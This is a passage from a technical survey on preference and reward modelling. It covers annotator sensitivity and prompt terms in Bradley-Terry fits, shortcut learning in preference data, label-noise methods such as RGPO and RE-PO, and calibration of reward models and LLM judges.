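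The theory behind the intervals of Yu and colleagues assumes a fixed panel of judges who cast more and more votes. This assumption suits language-model judges, which a developer can query repeatedly. Yu and colleagues extend the theory to judges whose own comparisons don't link all the generators, but advise against relying on this version unless data are very limited, because its assumptions are hard to verify.

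In a public arena, new votes come mostly from new people, so the number of annotator sensitivities to estimate rises with the number of votes, and the individual estimates never become precise. Fang and colleagues review extensive theory for the case where the number of competitors grows, but write that the foundations for models with individual annotator effects remain largely open.

Estimating a separate θ for each person can ruin the scores. Suppose that thousands of annotators each vote once on the same two pairs, and that the quality gap is larger in the first pair. Whatever the two gaps are, an infinite θ perfectly fits anyone who gets both pairs right, and a θ of minus infinity perfectly fits anyone who gets both wrong. So only annotators with one right and one wrong affect the estimated ratio of the gaps.

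If the estimated gaps are equal, the best θ for an annotator who got one of two pairs right is zero, and the probability of their two votes is 1/4. Making one gap much larger than the other raises this probability towards 1/2. If the first gap is the larger one, a small positive θ fits someone who got only the first pair right, because it makes their vote on that pair nearly certain and leaves the other close to 50%. A small negative θ fits someone who got only the second pair right, because it makes their wrong vote on the first pair nearly certain and also leaves the other close to 50%. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the ratio between the gaps is therefore infinite or zero, regardless of the true ratio. Requiring θ to be positive recovers the right order of the gaps in large samples, but the estimated ratio still goes to an extreme.

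When most annotators have few labels, adding more annotators like them does not remove the error in the generator estimates. A hierarchical model avoids this error because it averages over the likely values of each annotator's θ instead of choosing the single best value. Partial pooling therefore matters even if only the generator estimates are of interest.

### Checking a fitted model

The first check is to fit the model from several random starts. If the runs produce reversed or otherwise different rankings, the constraints are too weak or the algorithm has stopped at different local optima.

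A simulation can then show whether the data are sufficient. The user picks plausible parameter values, generates artificial votes from them, refits the model and compares the estimates with the original values. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the squared errors were roughly inversely proportional to the number of votes. But their panels had only 5 to 20 judges, with votes spread evenly among them. A useful simulation should copy the real dataset's pattern of who judged what, including the people with only two votes.

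The next check is the average log loss on votes held back from the fit, which reveals errors that accuracy misses. Suppose an annotator with a θ of 0.25 judges pairs with a gap of 2. They pick the better response 62% of the time, but the plain model predicts 88%. Correcting θ lowers the expected log loss from 0.88 to 0.66 without changing the predicted winner. Guessing 50% would give 0.69. Holding back random votes tests predictions for annotators already in the fit. Testing predictions for new annotators requires holding back all of an annotator's votes.

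Every comparison should include the plain Bradley-Terry model, since extra parameters may only fit noise. Yu and colleagues tested a stepwise procedure on simulated datasets of 3,000 votes. The procedure first uses held-out votes to test whether taste traits are needed. If they aren't, it checks whether equal sensitivities lie within the joint 95% confidence region.

The procedure left out the traits in all 50 datasets where annotators differed only in sensitivity, and included them in all 50 with a taste trait. When 10% of the labels were flipped at random, it added a trait in only two of 50 datasets. Equal sensitivities were compatible with 49 of 50 datasets from the plain model and with none of the 50 that had substantial differences in sensitivity. These datasets were balanced, so the procedure may be less reliable when most annotators have only a few votes.

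## Training a reward model with annotator and prompt terms

The joint model becomes a reward model when a network's reward r(x, y) takes the place of the generator's mean and the residual together. For a vote in which annotator k chose y_w over y_l, write D = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) for the reward gap. The loss for that vote is

loss = −log σ(a_x θ_k D + γ (c_w − c_l) + β t + u_k (v_w − v_l))

where t is 1 if the winner was on the left and −1 if it was on the right. With a_x and θ_k equal to 1 and the other terms at zero, this is the ordinary reward-model loss. Training adjusts the network and the other parameters together by gradient descent. A penalty for moving θ_k away from the group mean provides partial pooling for annotators with few votes.

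### How far one vote moves the reward

Let p be the predicted probability of the recorded choice. The derivative of the loss with respect to the reward gap D is −a_x θ_k (1 − p), so training on a vote increases D. The table gives the magnitude of this derivative at several values of D, with a_x = 1 and no additive terms. It also gives the magnitude for two other ways to discount a vote, multiplying its ordinary loss by 0.5 and assuming that the annotator reports honestly 80% of the time.

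| Treatment of the vote | Gap of 2 | Gap of 0 | Gap of −2 | Gap of −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Sensitivity 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Weight 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 80% honest reports | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

When the network scores the two responses equally or scores the rejected one higher, a vote from an annotator with a sensitivity of 0.5 moves the reward at most half as far as an ordinary annotator's vote. This limit doesn't hold when the network already scores the chosen response higher. At a gap of 2, the model gives the less sensitive annotator's vote a probability of only 73%, so the vote still moves the reward somewhat.

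A weight and a sensitivity look similar in the table but lead to different rewards. Suppose that all annotators choose A over B 73% of the time. With a weight of 0.5 on every vote, training still settles on a reward gap of 1, only more slowly. With a sensitivity of 0.5, it settles on a gap of 2, because annotators who notice only half of that gap would choose A 73% of the time. If the chosen response's reward is 6 below the other's, the flipping model treats the vote as a misclick and almost ignores it.

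### Terms that the network can absorb

The network takes the prompt and the response as input, but not the annotator's identity or the response's position on the screen. The learned reward can therefore include any term that depends only on the prompt and the response.

Prompt discrimination, a_x, is the clearest example of a parameter that votes cannot determine, however many are collected. Instead of using a discrimination of 0.25 for a greeting, the network can multiply its rewards for all answers to that greeting by 0.25 and make identical predictions. The model for generators avoided this problem by giving each generator the same mean on every prompt. A flexible reward model can leave a_x out and fit the votes equally well.

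Length raises the same difficulty. A response's length can be computed from its text, so the reward can still favor longer responses even when the loss has a separate length term (γ).

Annotator sensitivity θ can be separated from the reward scale if annotators label similar prompts. If one team labels only code and another only essays, the network can fit the difference between the teams by using a different reward scale for each subject. The two blocks of prompts in the earlier example would remain ambiguous.

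### What stays in use after training

After training, the developer keeps r(x, y) and sets the position term to zero. Setting u_k to zero as well makes the predictions reflect the average annotator's taste. The usual reference value for θ is 1, the panel average, but a developer who wants to predict careful annotators' choices can use their θ instead. If two responses' rewards differ by 0.405, the predicted win rate for the higher-reward response is 60% at θ = 1 and 69% at θ = 2.

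The reference value never changes which of two responses scores higher. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly to pick the best of several. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between scores. The survey by Liu and colleagues explains that, in the standard set-up, the best policy multiplies the original odds of producing A rather than B by e^(gap/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty for changing the language model.

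This matters if a developer has kept a_x as a separate term. In the earlier example of a 60% win rate, a reward gap of 0.405 with a discrimination of 1 fits the votes as well as a gap of 1.62 with a discrimination of 0.25. At τ = 1, the smaller gap multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the larger one by 5. The developer can't tell from the votes whether people hardly care about the difference, in which case the product of a_x and r is the better reward, or whether the difference is important but hard to see, in which case r alone is better.

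### The generator's average

Dropping generator effects after training would discard real differences in quality if each generator had a separate effect and the network predicted only the residual.

Suppose generator A's mean quality is 1.5 above generator B's. A writes an answer at its mean, and B writes one 0.5 above its own. A's answer is better by 1.0, but a network that scores only the residuals scores B's higher by 0.5. If the residuals must average zero for each generator, the reward cannot include any average difference between generators, even if A's answers are better because they contain fewer mistakes. Without that constraint, the fit can divide the difference between the network and the generator effects in many ways. A single number per generator is easy to fit, so the generator effects may capture much of what the network should have learned from the text.

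Leaving out the generator effect creates the opposite risk, because the network may learn to recognise which generator wrote a response. In the earlier example with a generator gap of 1 and varying responses, A won 68% of the votes, so a network that recognises only A's style would match 68% of them. Perfect knowledge of each response's quality would raise this only to about 76%. The difference is larger on pairs from a single generator, where the style-based network would match 50% of the votes and perfect knowledge would match about 73%.

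### Evidence of shortcuts

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. It uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss but replaces r(x, y) with a constant times the logarithm of a ratio: the response's probability under the current model divided by its probability at the start of training.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied datasets in which a larger model writes every preferred response and a smaller one every rejected response. Suppose a style feature appears in a share p_c of the larger model's responses and p_r of the smaller model's. A rule that looks only at this feature then finds the preferred response with accuracy

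1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the rule is right 75% of the time. More data from the same two generators would not weaken the shortcut. A feature that marks the larger model on mathematics and the smaller one on code may look neutral on average, but a network can distinguish the subjects and still use the feature as a shortcut.

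Real generators differed strongly in the length or formatting of their answers. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the preferred answer was longer in 55% of pairs in a dataset with many generators and a language-model judge. Two pairings of Olmo 2 models had little length bias, so Curci and colleagues looked at formatting instead. On grade-school mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only formatting features such as bold text and hash marks distinguished the two models' answers with an AUC of 0.83 for one of the Olmo pairings and 1.00 for another pair of models.

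The shortcuts coincided with worse training results. A small Olmo model gained an average of 4.8 points across four benchmarks when trained on the dataset with many generators, but lost an average of 0.1 points when trained on single pairs. The two datasets also differ in their labels, because the judge could prefer a weaker model's answer when it was better, while the single-pair method always preferred the stronger model's. A fairer test used nine generators but still preferred the answer from the generally stronger one. Compared with single pairs, this increased the average gain for three of the four trained models, including from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B, and slightly reduced it for the fourth. Generator variety seems to help, but it explains only part of the difference.

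Reward models may also favour the style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared reward models' scores with how probable each response was under one language model relative to others. The two were significantly correlated for several model families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Responses from these families are common in preference data, so the reward models may have learned to prefer their familiar style. The correlations could also arise if these families write better answers.

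### Remedies for author recognition

When both responses in a pair come from the same generator, the reward model can't predict the winner by recognizing which generator wrote each response. Sun and colleagues describe this as the normal set-up for reward modelling, using the language model that the developer wants to improve. But the responses differ less in quality, so the labels are noisier, and the reward model is trained only on the kinds of mistakes that this generator makes. A mixed dataset could include enough single-generator pairs that recognizing the generator would be a poor way to predict the winner.

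Another option is to target particular cues, such as padding, jargon or flattery. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes pairs in which one response is a copy of the other, altered to contain more of a cue. Adding such pairs with the altered response as the loser trains the reward model not to reward the cue itself. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) instead weights the original pairs. It estimates how increasing each pair's weight would change the loss on different parts of RM-Bench, chooses weights that should reduce the bias, and retrains the reward model.

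Both methods need someone to specify the bias first, and the second also depends on the benchmark's labels. Land and Bikel audited RM-Bench and flagged many items as suspect, so weights that improve results on it could be fitting some wrong labels.

The joint model suggests a compromise that does not require a list of cues. Each generator gets an offset δ_g beside the network's reward, with a penalty that shrinks the offset towards zero:

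log-odds = θ_k [(r_A − r_B) + (δ_A − δ_B)]

A very strong penalty on the offsets effectively removes them and brings back the risk of author recognition. If the penalty is very weak, the offsets can absorb real quality differences, which are then lost when the developer drops the offsets. A moderate penalty lets an offset explain part of a generator's advantage while still training the network to predict the rest from the text.

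One can check the balance after training by comparing each generator's average reward with its score in a plain Bradley-Terry fit. If A leads B by 1.5 in the plain fit but only by 0.3 in average reward, the offsets account for most of the difference and need a stronger penalty. This check cannot show whether the difference that remains in the reward reflects quality or style, so the reward model still needs testing on pairs of responses from a single generator. The compromise follows from the model but has not yet been shown to work on real preference data.

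### Annotator terms in an explicit reward model

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* describes TriTrust-PBRL, an existing robot-control method that uses the loss with a sensitivity θ for each annotator. It trains a reward network on people's choices between two recordings of a robot's behaviour. Each annotator's θ can be negative, so the method can reverse votes as well as discount them. It fixes the scale by dividing every θ by the largest in absolute value.

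The starting values again affect whether the fit finds the right direction for the reward. The method sets all initial rewards to zero and all sensitivities to the same value, so the first step is a plain Bradley-Terry fit in which the majority determines the direction. In 200 simulations with three reliable annotators and one who reversed the reward, the method always found the right direction. When it started from large random rewards, it did so in 36% of runs. With one reliable annotator and three who reversed the reward, starting from zero always produced the reversed reward.

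In a simulated task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, one of four annotators voted in reverse. A policy trained with the method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with nearly 0% for the ordinary method. On a walking task, the sensitivity loss also led to a higher return, about 950 against 850 for a label-flipping loss with the same reward network. The simulated votes followed the sensitivity formula, which gave that loss an advantage.

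No two simulated annotators judged the same pair, a case the paper's identifiability theorem does not cover. The shared network connected their votes, because a vote on one recording also changes the rewards for similar ones. This works if recordings are assigned to annotators at random. It would help little if each annotator judged a different kind of behaviour, because the network could then fit differences in annotator sensitivity by changing the rewards.

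Related methods relax the assumption of one θ per person. According to *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Czempin, Freedman and colleagues (2025) trained a reward network while estimating each annotator's expertise, which can vary with the situation. They did not allow negative expertise values, and they used trusted validation data to choose which version of the network to keep. Liu and colleagues' survey also covers models in which sensitivity depends on the type of prompt or the annotator's background. Such models suit an annotator who judges code well and essays poorly, but they need more votes per person.

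Work on reward models for language has more often modelled annotators' tastes or the reliability of individual votes. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) adds an input, z, to the reward network, and a second network infers z from several choices by the same annotator. The reward r(x, y, z) can then rank responses differently for different people, but someone has to choose z before using the reward model. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* mentions RAPL, a 2025 method by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan that estimates how reliable each vote is and weights it accordingly when training the reward model.

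### Cleaning the labels before training

Two-stage methods first use the votes to infer better labels or weights, then train on these without using annotator identities. The approach is simple and works with any training method, but the first stage cannot learn from the text. If several annotators make the same mistake on one pair, their agreement makes the label look certain, even if votes on similar responses contradict it.

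Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) is the method for which Huang and colleagues adapted Dawid-Skene to preference labels with ties. The first stage keeps the most probable label of each pair and discards pairs for which that label is a tie. The second stage runs DPO with a weight on each pair. To compute the weight, RGPO counts the votes in proportion to each annotator's reliability and derives an agreement score s, which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The weight is

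weight = (tanh(s) + 1) / 2

A unanimous pair gets 0.88, a 3-1 split among equally reliable annotators gets 0.59, and an even split gets 0.50. The discounts are mild.

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the helpfulness votes of MultiPref's 227 annotators. A language-model judge then compared the trained model's answers with those of older versions of GPT-4 on two benchmarks. The table gives win rates in per cent, adjusted for answer length on AlpacaEval 2.

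| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.28 | 36.9 |
| DPO with equally weighted votes | 35.55 | 43.7 |
| The same, without the least confident pairs | 36.08 | 45.2 |
| RGPO, agreement weights only | 35.77 | 42.5 |
| RGPO, inferred labels only | 37.48 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 38.30 | 46.6 |

The full method scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on Arena-Hard. Most of that gain came from the inferred labels, and the agreement weights helped only when combined with them. Using s itself as the weight, which discounts disagreement much more heavily, gave 35.54 on AlpacaEval 2, no better than DPO.

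Under the inferred labels, 29% of pairs were ties, compared with 12% under equal voting. RGPO therefore trained on 19% fewer pairs, and part of its gain may come from leaving out ambiguous ones. Removing pairs on which annotators had reported low confidence achieved about half of the Arena-Hard gain without any model of the annotators. The inferred labels outperformed this simple filter by 0.2 points on Arena-Hard and 1.4 on AlpacaEval 2.

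Results on Qwen2.5-7B were less consistent. RGPO raised the length-adjusted win rate with all three training methods, but on Arena-Hard it lowered the DPO score from 78.2 to 77.1 and the score of IPO, a variant of DPO, from 81.3 to 80.9. It raised the Arena-Hard score of SimPO, another variant, from 82.8 to 85.2.

Dawid-Skene has no difficulty parameter, so estimating reliability scores jointly with the true labels does not ensure that the scores account for the difficulty of the comparisons, contrary to what Huang and colleagues write. Suppose two equally skilled annotators are right on 95% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones. If 80% of the first annotator's pairs are easy and 80% of the second's are hard, their overall accuracies are 88% and 67%. Even with the true labels known, the model would rate the second as much less reliable. Joint estimation reduces this penalty somewhat because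 annotators on both sides of an evenly split vote get partial credit, but those who vote with a clear majority on an easy pair still get nearly full credit.

The HelpSteer2 experiment has a more basic problem, which is that it had no annotator identities. Huang and colleagues instead treated each annotation's position in the record as an annotator, which produced six artificial annotators with estimated reliabilities from 0.48 to 0.70. They take these differences and the improved benchmark results as evidence that the positions carry useful information. That may be true, but one position can combine annotations from many people. If later positions exist only for pairs that needed extra annotators, for example, they will show more disagreement regardless of who the annotators are. With DPO on Llama-3-8B, RGPO raised the Arena-Hard score from 35.0 to 36.7, just below the 36.9 of the model before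 preference training.

### Reweighting labels during training

*RE-PO*, first released in 2025 as Robust Preference Optimization, connects the two stages. It uses the label-flipping model, with η_k for the probability that annotator k's label is correct, and lets the language model's current predictions help to judge each label. If p is the predicted probability of the recorded choice, the probability that the label is correct is

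w = p η_k / (p η_k + (1 − p)(1 − η_k))

The method then trains on a mixture of the recorded label, with weight w, and its opposite, with weight 1 − w. Each η_k moves towards the average w of annotator k's labels. With η_k = 0.9, w is 0.9 for a label to which the model gives a probability of 50%, and 0.08 for one to which it gives a probability of 1%.

The push on the reward gap is w − p, which stays positive as long as η_k is above one half. In the last case it is 0.07, compared with 0.99 under the ordinary loss. A very surprising label from a generally honest annotator therefore has little effect, but such a low w does not flip the direction of training, contrary to the paper's description.

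On MultiPref, with a separate η_k for each annotator, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% with DPO to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B, and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. The main experiments used data without annotator identities and treated all labels as coming from one person. The gains over DPO there were similar or larger, at 3.3 points for Llama-3-8B and 7.0 for Mistral-7B. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving less weight to surprising labels, regardless of who gave them. Running MultiPref with a single shared η would show how much the annotator identities add.

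The largest gain also depended on the starting value of η. Mistral-7B reached 35.5% when η started at 0.9, but only about 31% when it started at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99. With DPO, it reached 28.5%.

RGPO, RE-PO and the experiments by Curci and colleagues all trained language models directly, and none tested a separate reward model on held-out votes. A chatbot can improve because training skipped confusing pairs, even if the probabilities implied by its training match people's votes less closely.

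## Whether the separation improves reward-model calibration

Researchers check a reward model's probabilities by comparing them with votes not used in training. If annotator and prompt terms help, the probabilities should fit those votes better. The size of any improvement depends on whose votes the model predicts.

### Measuring calibration on pairs

The log loss is the average of −log p over the held-back votes, where p is the predicted probability of the response that won. Its expected value is lowest when every prediction equals the true probability, so overconfident or underconfident predictions raise it on average. The log loss measures more than calibration, though, because it also falls when a model gets better at distinguishing good responses from bad ones.

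The expected calibration error (ECE) looks at calibration alone. The analyst sorts the predictions into bins, such as 60% to 70%, and averages the distance between the predictions and the results:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average prediction in bin b − observed win rate in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 600 responses a 60% chance of winning, and 58% of them win. It gives another 400 a 90% chance, and 80% of those win. The ECE is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 percentage points. A reliability diagram plots the observed win rate in each bin against the average prediction. Points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. In this example, the point for the 90% bin lies 10 percentage points below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident.

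Preference datasets usually list the winner first, so an analyst who always asks for the probability of the recorded winner will observe a win rate of 100% in every bin. Shen and colleagues conclude that only a perfect predictor that assigns probabilities of 0 or 1 can reach zero calibration error, which is true of pairs listed this way. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids the problem by including each pair in both orders, with the outcome reversed.

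On such a set, a model that always predicts 50% has an ECE of zero, although its log loss is 0.69, no better than chance. Errors can also cancel within a bin. If a model predicts 70% for both coding and writing pairs, but the responses it rates higher win 80% of the coding pairs and 60% of the writing pairs, it will look calibrated on an even mix. It is therefore worth reporting both ECE and log loss separately for each kind of prompt.

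Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) prove in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that calibration on pairs does not guarantee calibration on larger sets. In their experiments, one method predicted pairwise choices well but gave poor probabilities for longer rankings after they combined its pairwise predictions into a single set of scores. A developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of several responses would have to check calibration on those choices separately.

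### Whose vote to predict

Suppose half of the annotators have a slope of 1.5 on the quality gap and the other half have a slope of 0.2. The table gives the probability that the better response wins under four definitions of winning.

| Quality gap | Annotator with slope 1.5 | Annotator with slope 0.2 | Random annotator | Majority of five random annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 55% | 68% | 81% |
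| 2 | 95% | 60% | 78% | 92% |
| 6 | 99.99% | 77% | 88% | 99% |

Each column is correct for its own target. Training on pooled votes targets a random annotator's preference, because the pooled loss, as Dong and colleagues write it, compares the model with the average preference across annotators. Keeping only majority verdicts changes the target to the last column, where the numbers depend on panel size. With 101 annotators, the majority would pick the better response more than 99.9% of the time even at a gap of 1.

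A reward model that predicts 82% at a gap of 1 is therefore correct for careful annotators but 14 points too confident for annotators chosen at random. If the developer then calibrates it on everyone's votes, its prediction will fall to 68%, losing the benefit of separating the annotators. A developer who wants the probabilities for careful annotators needs to check them against held-out votes from careful annotators.

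Benchmarks with an answer key have yet another target, the response their builders consider better. When Shen and colleagues flipped some of UltraFeedback's labels, the trained model's calibration error fell on RewardBench, a benchmark of this kind, probably because the model had been overconfident.

### What separate slopes could add

In the example above, the random annotator's log-odds are 0.77 at a gap of 1 and 1.24 at a gap of 2. They grow 1.6-fold while the gap doubles, so no single slope fits both. If the two gaps are equally common, the best single slope is about 0.66, which predicts that the annotator picks the better response 66% and 79% of the time, while the actual rates are 68% and 78%. The error is larger on clear pairs. At a gap of 6, the same slope predicts 98%, but the actual rate is only 88%.

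This is a reason to expect some gain from separate slopes, but the gain is tiny on the closer pairs. Over gaps of 1 and 2, the average log loss is 0.579 with the best single slope and 0.578 with the exact pooled probabilities. It falls to 0.507 if the model is given each annotator's slope and told who is voting. Nearly all of the possible gain comes from knowing who is voting, and that part is unavailable when the task is to predict an anonymous vote.

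Developers can also repair the pooled probabilities without any annotator terms. Temperature scaling divides every reward gap by one number T:

P(A beats B) = σ((r_A − r_B) / T)

The developer chooses T to minimise the log loss on a separate set of votes. A T above 1 makes the predictions less confident. Platt scaling adds an offset, which makes sense for pairs only if position matters. Isotonic regression fits any non-decreasing step function, so it can correct more complicated errors but needs more data, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). Given the right scores, isotonic regression could reproduce the 68%, 78% and 88% in the table, because the pooled win rate depends only on the gap.

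The network can compensate for part of the problem during training. When each prompt has only two responses, it can learn a reward gap of 0.77 for one pair and 1.24 for another. A contradiction arises only if annotators compare three or more responses to the same prompt, because the reward gaps must then be additive.

A flexible network can also learn the effect of prompt terms without modelling them separately. This is because yes-or-no votes determine only the reward gap divided by the prompt's noise scale (the inverse of its discrimination), as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that the same score may mean one thing for a coding question and another for creative writing, which a single calibration curve cannot correct. With plenty of data, the network learns the right scale for each kind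 of prompt, but with too little it makes errors that one temperature cannot correct, so prompt terms are most likely to help when votes are scarce.

The predicted probabilities can improve while accuracy stays the same, because positive slopes never change the predicted winner. In their tests, Yu and colleagues found nearly equal accuracy for the sensitivity-only and pooled models, but this is weak evidence about calibration. The small reduction in squared error in the *am-ELO* experiment concerned generator ratings, not a reward model.

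### Sensitivities against fitted temperatures

Qian and colleagues describe BT-sigma as a kind of calibration without human labels, and they compared it with temperature scaling. For each judge and each aspect of quality, they chose the temperature that minimised the ECE against human judgments, then fitted a plain Bradley-Terry model to the adjusted probabilities. On SummEval, the average rank correlation with human scores was 50.5 for BT-sigma and 50.2 for temperature scaling. On a dataset of chatbot replies, it was 59.8 for BT-sigma and 58.4 for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling did better on three of the eight aspects, but it had an advantage because the temperatures were fitted on the same judgments used for the test, as no separate data were available.

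BT-sigma does impressively well for a method without human labels, but a rank correlation doesn't measure calibration. BT-sigma puts the judges on a common scale relative to one another. If every judge reported log-odds twice as large as they should be, the fitted quality gaps would roughly double, the ranking would stay the same, and the probabilities would be just as overconfident as before. Correcting an error that all judges share requires some human votes.

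### The reliability of a single verdict

An average over many verdicts can be right even when the probability given for one of them is badly wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, released in October 2026, estimates which individual verdicts from a panel of language-model judges are likely to be mistaken. Its method, SCUR, uses no human labels. It takes the judges' stated probabilities and fits the formula described earlier to them, with a shared preference for each item and a slope for each judge.

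The team used half of the items to fit the judges' parameters, 30% as a reference set and 20% for testing. For each new item, they estimated the shared preference from all judges but one and used it to predict the remaining judge's probability. Three warning signs follow from these predictions:

- Uncertainty is high when the average predicted probability is close to 50%.
- Cross-entropy is high when a judge's stated probability differs from the prediction based on the others, or when the judge is unsure.
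- Sensitivity is high when swapping the two answers or rewording the instructions would change the predicted probabilities a lot.

SCUR converts each sign to a percentile z within the reference set and combines the three:

risk = 1 − [(1 − z_1)(1 − z_2)(1 − z_3)]^(1/3)

Percentiles of 84%, 78% and 75% give a risk score of 0.79. One very high percentile is enough to raise the score. On one Arena item, all the judges agreed and the verdict was wrong, but sensitivity was at the top of its range and the risk score was 0.97.

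The tests covered five benchmarks. Two had no data on changed presentation, so SCUR used only the first two signs there. In each column, the table compares SCUR with the best of four simpler measures, such as how evenly the votes split or the uncertainty of a Dawid-Skene model. The AUC is the probability that a wrong verdict gets a higher risk score than a correct one. The last two columns give the error rate in the half of items with the lowest risk scores.

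| Benchmark | Judges | Test items | Panel's error rate | AUC, best simple measure | AUC, SCUR | Error in safest half, best simple measure | Error in safest half, SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 3,465 | 34.3% | 0.674 | 0.696 | 22.2% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 6 | 4,000 | 19.4% | 0.728 | 0.732 | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 17 | 5,617 | 23.0% | 0.787 | 0.794 | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 5 | 83 | 37.1% | 0.640 | 0.654 | 26.5% | 23.8% |
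| LLMEval² | 5 | 40 | 21.0% | 0.603 | 0.632 | 17.0% | 16.0% |

SCUR came first in every comparison, usually by a small margin. The improvement is clearest on Chatbot Arena and, for the safest half of the verdicts, on MMLU. On HaluEval it is about the size of the variation between runs, and the last two benchmarks are too small to support strong conclusions. SCUR also had the highest average AUC among items on which at least 80% of the judges agreed, where vote counts are little help in spotting errors. The scores remained useful when the team replaced majority voting with other rules for combining the judges' votes, including Dawid-Skene and GLAD. Averaged over the benchmarks and five such rules, accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points when they kept the safest 80% of the verdicts and by 12.2 points when they kept the safest half.

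These results support modelling judges separately, but they only test how well the scores rank verdicts by risk. A score of 0.79 doesn't mean a 79% chance of error. The comparison is also between whole scores, so it doesn't show how much the judges' slopes contribute. A developer could convert the scores into probabilities by measuring the error rate at each level of risk in a labelled sample. This should work reasonably well on the three large benchmarks, because the error rate rose steadily from the lowest fifth of the scores to the highest.

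### Direct tests on reward models

The closest direct test comes from Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, who used PRISM, where participants rated responses from 0 to 100. Raj trained one reward model on everyone's preferences and then fitted a line for each of 1,394 participants:

rating = α_j × reward + β_j

The slope α_j is how many rating points participant j gives for one unit of reward, and the offset β_j is the participant's general rating level. Partial pooling shrank both towards the average. Fitting a line for each participant in this way, instead of one line for everyone, lowered the typical error in predicting held-out ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.6%. Most of the improvement came from the offsets, which alone lowered the error by 7.5%, compared with 0.7% for the slopes alone. An offset reflects how harshly or leniently a participant rates, so it cancels when the same person compares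 two responses.

Raj also measured the pairwise log loss, which fell by 5.7% on average. The median change was close to zero, and the improvement came from a minority of participants on hard pairs. Raj attributes the improvement to people with unusual offsets, which is puzzling because offsets should cancel here too. The baseline was a single line fitted to ratings, so a temperature fitted to the votes would have been harder to beat. Accuracy was 68.34% with and without the personal lines, as expected when nearly all slopes are positive.

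The gain also depends on the data. On MultiPref, the error fell by only 0.5%, although Raj's formula had predicted 18%. Raj attributes the gap to MultiPref's ordered answer categories. On PRISM, the method helped only when participants had given at least five ratings, and with about three it did worse than the single line. Even with all the data, it made predictions worse for 28% of participants.

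Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, grouped the votes in HH-RLHF by the human value behind each choice and trained a reward model that gives each group its own temperature and its own adjustment to the reward. To check calibration, they fitted a straight line to each group's reliability diagram. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means overconfidence. The slopes averaged 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.06 between groups, compared with 1.13 and 0.15 for a model trained without groups. Accuracy was 64% with groups and 61% without.

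Groups evidently matter for calibration here, but a simpler model with a separate output for each group did almost as well, with slopes averaging 0.96 and an accuracy of 63%. The temperatures may therefore add little. The groups also represent values rather than people, so a developer has to know which value a future voter will apply. Parappan and Henao did not include a model with one fitted temperature in their comparison.

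Methods without annotator terms already calibrate reward models fairly well. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) corrects open-source preference models with histogram binning, which replaces each prediction with the observed win rate in its bin. When the bins were fitted on half of the data, calibration improved on the other half in both datasets plotted. *WildReward* (2026) similarly fits Platt scaling to score gaps on half of a benchmark and measures the ECE on the rest. In *RewardUQ*, several kinds of ensembles and a Bayesian method all had an ECE below 0.1 on RewardBench. An ensemble trains several versions of the reward model and measures uncertainty by how much they differ. That uncertainty comes from limited data, whereas sensitivities describe noisy voters, so the two could complement each other.

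Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of existing reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses. Models with better calibration tended to be more accurate, but the calibration and accuracy rankings differed, most of all on mathematics and on following precise instructions. It remains open whether modelling annotators can improve calibration, because none of these studies uses human votes to compare annotator or prompt terms with temperature scaling, label smoothing and ensembles, and no other study seems to have done so.

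### An experiment that would settle it

The experiment needs individual votes, annotator identities and several annotators per pair, so MultiPref is a natural choice. A team could train the same network in several ways: with the ordinary loss, with label smoothing, as an ensemble, with a partially pooled sensitivity for each annotator, and with prompt discriminations predicted from the text. Label smoothing trains the network as if a fixed share of labels were wrong. If that share is 10% and 68% of voters prefer a response, the network learns to predict 64%. This reduces overconfidence from overfitting but moves correct probabilities too close to 50%.

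Each version should then get its own fitted temperature, so that an improvement in overall scale isn't attributed to the annotator terms. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), which compares training objectives, is a good template. It fits one temperature per reward model on 11,026 pairs and measures log loss and squared error on 11,535 pairs from other prompts.

The test has to cover known and new annotators separately. For new annotators, the team would hold back all their votes and either use the average sensitivity or predict each annotator's sensitivity from recorded features. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that computes sensitivity from such features. Another run with shuffled annotator identities would show whether the extra parameters help for reasons unrelated to differences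 between annotators.

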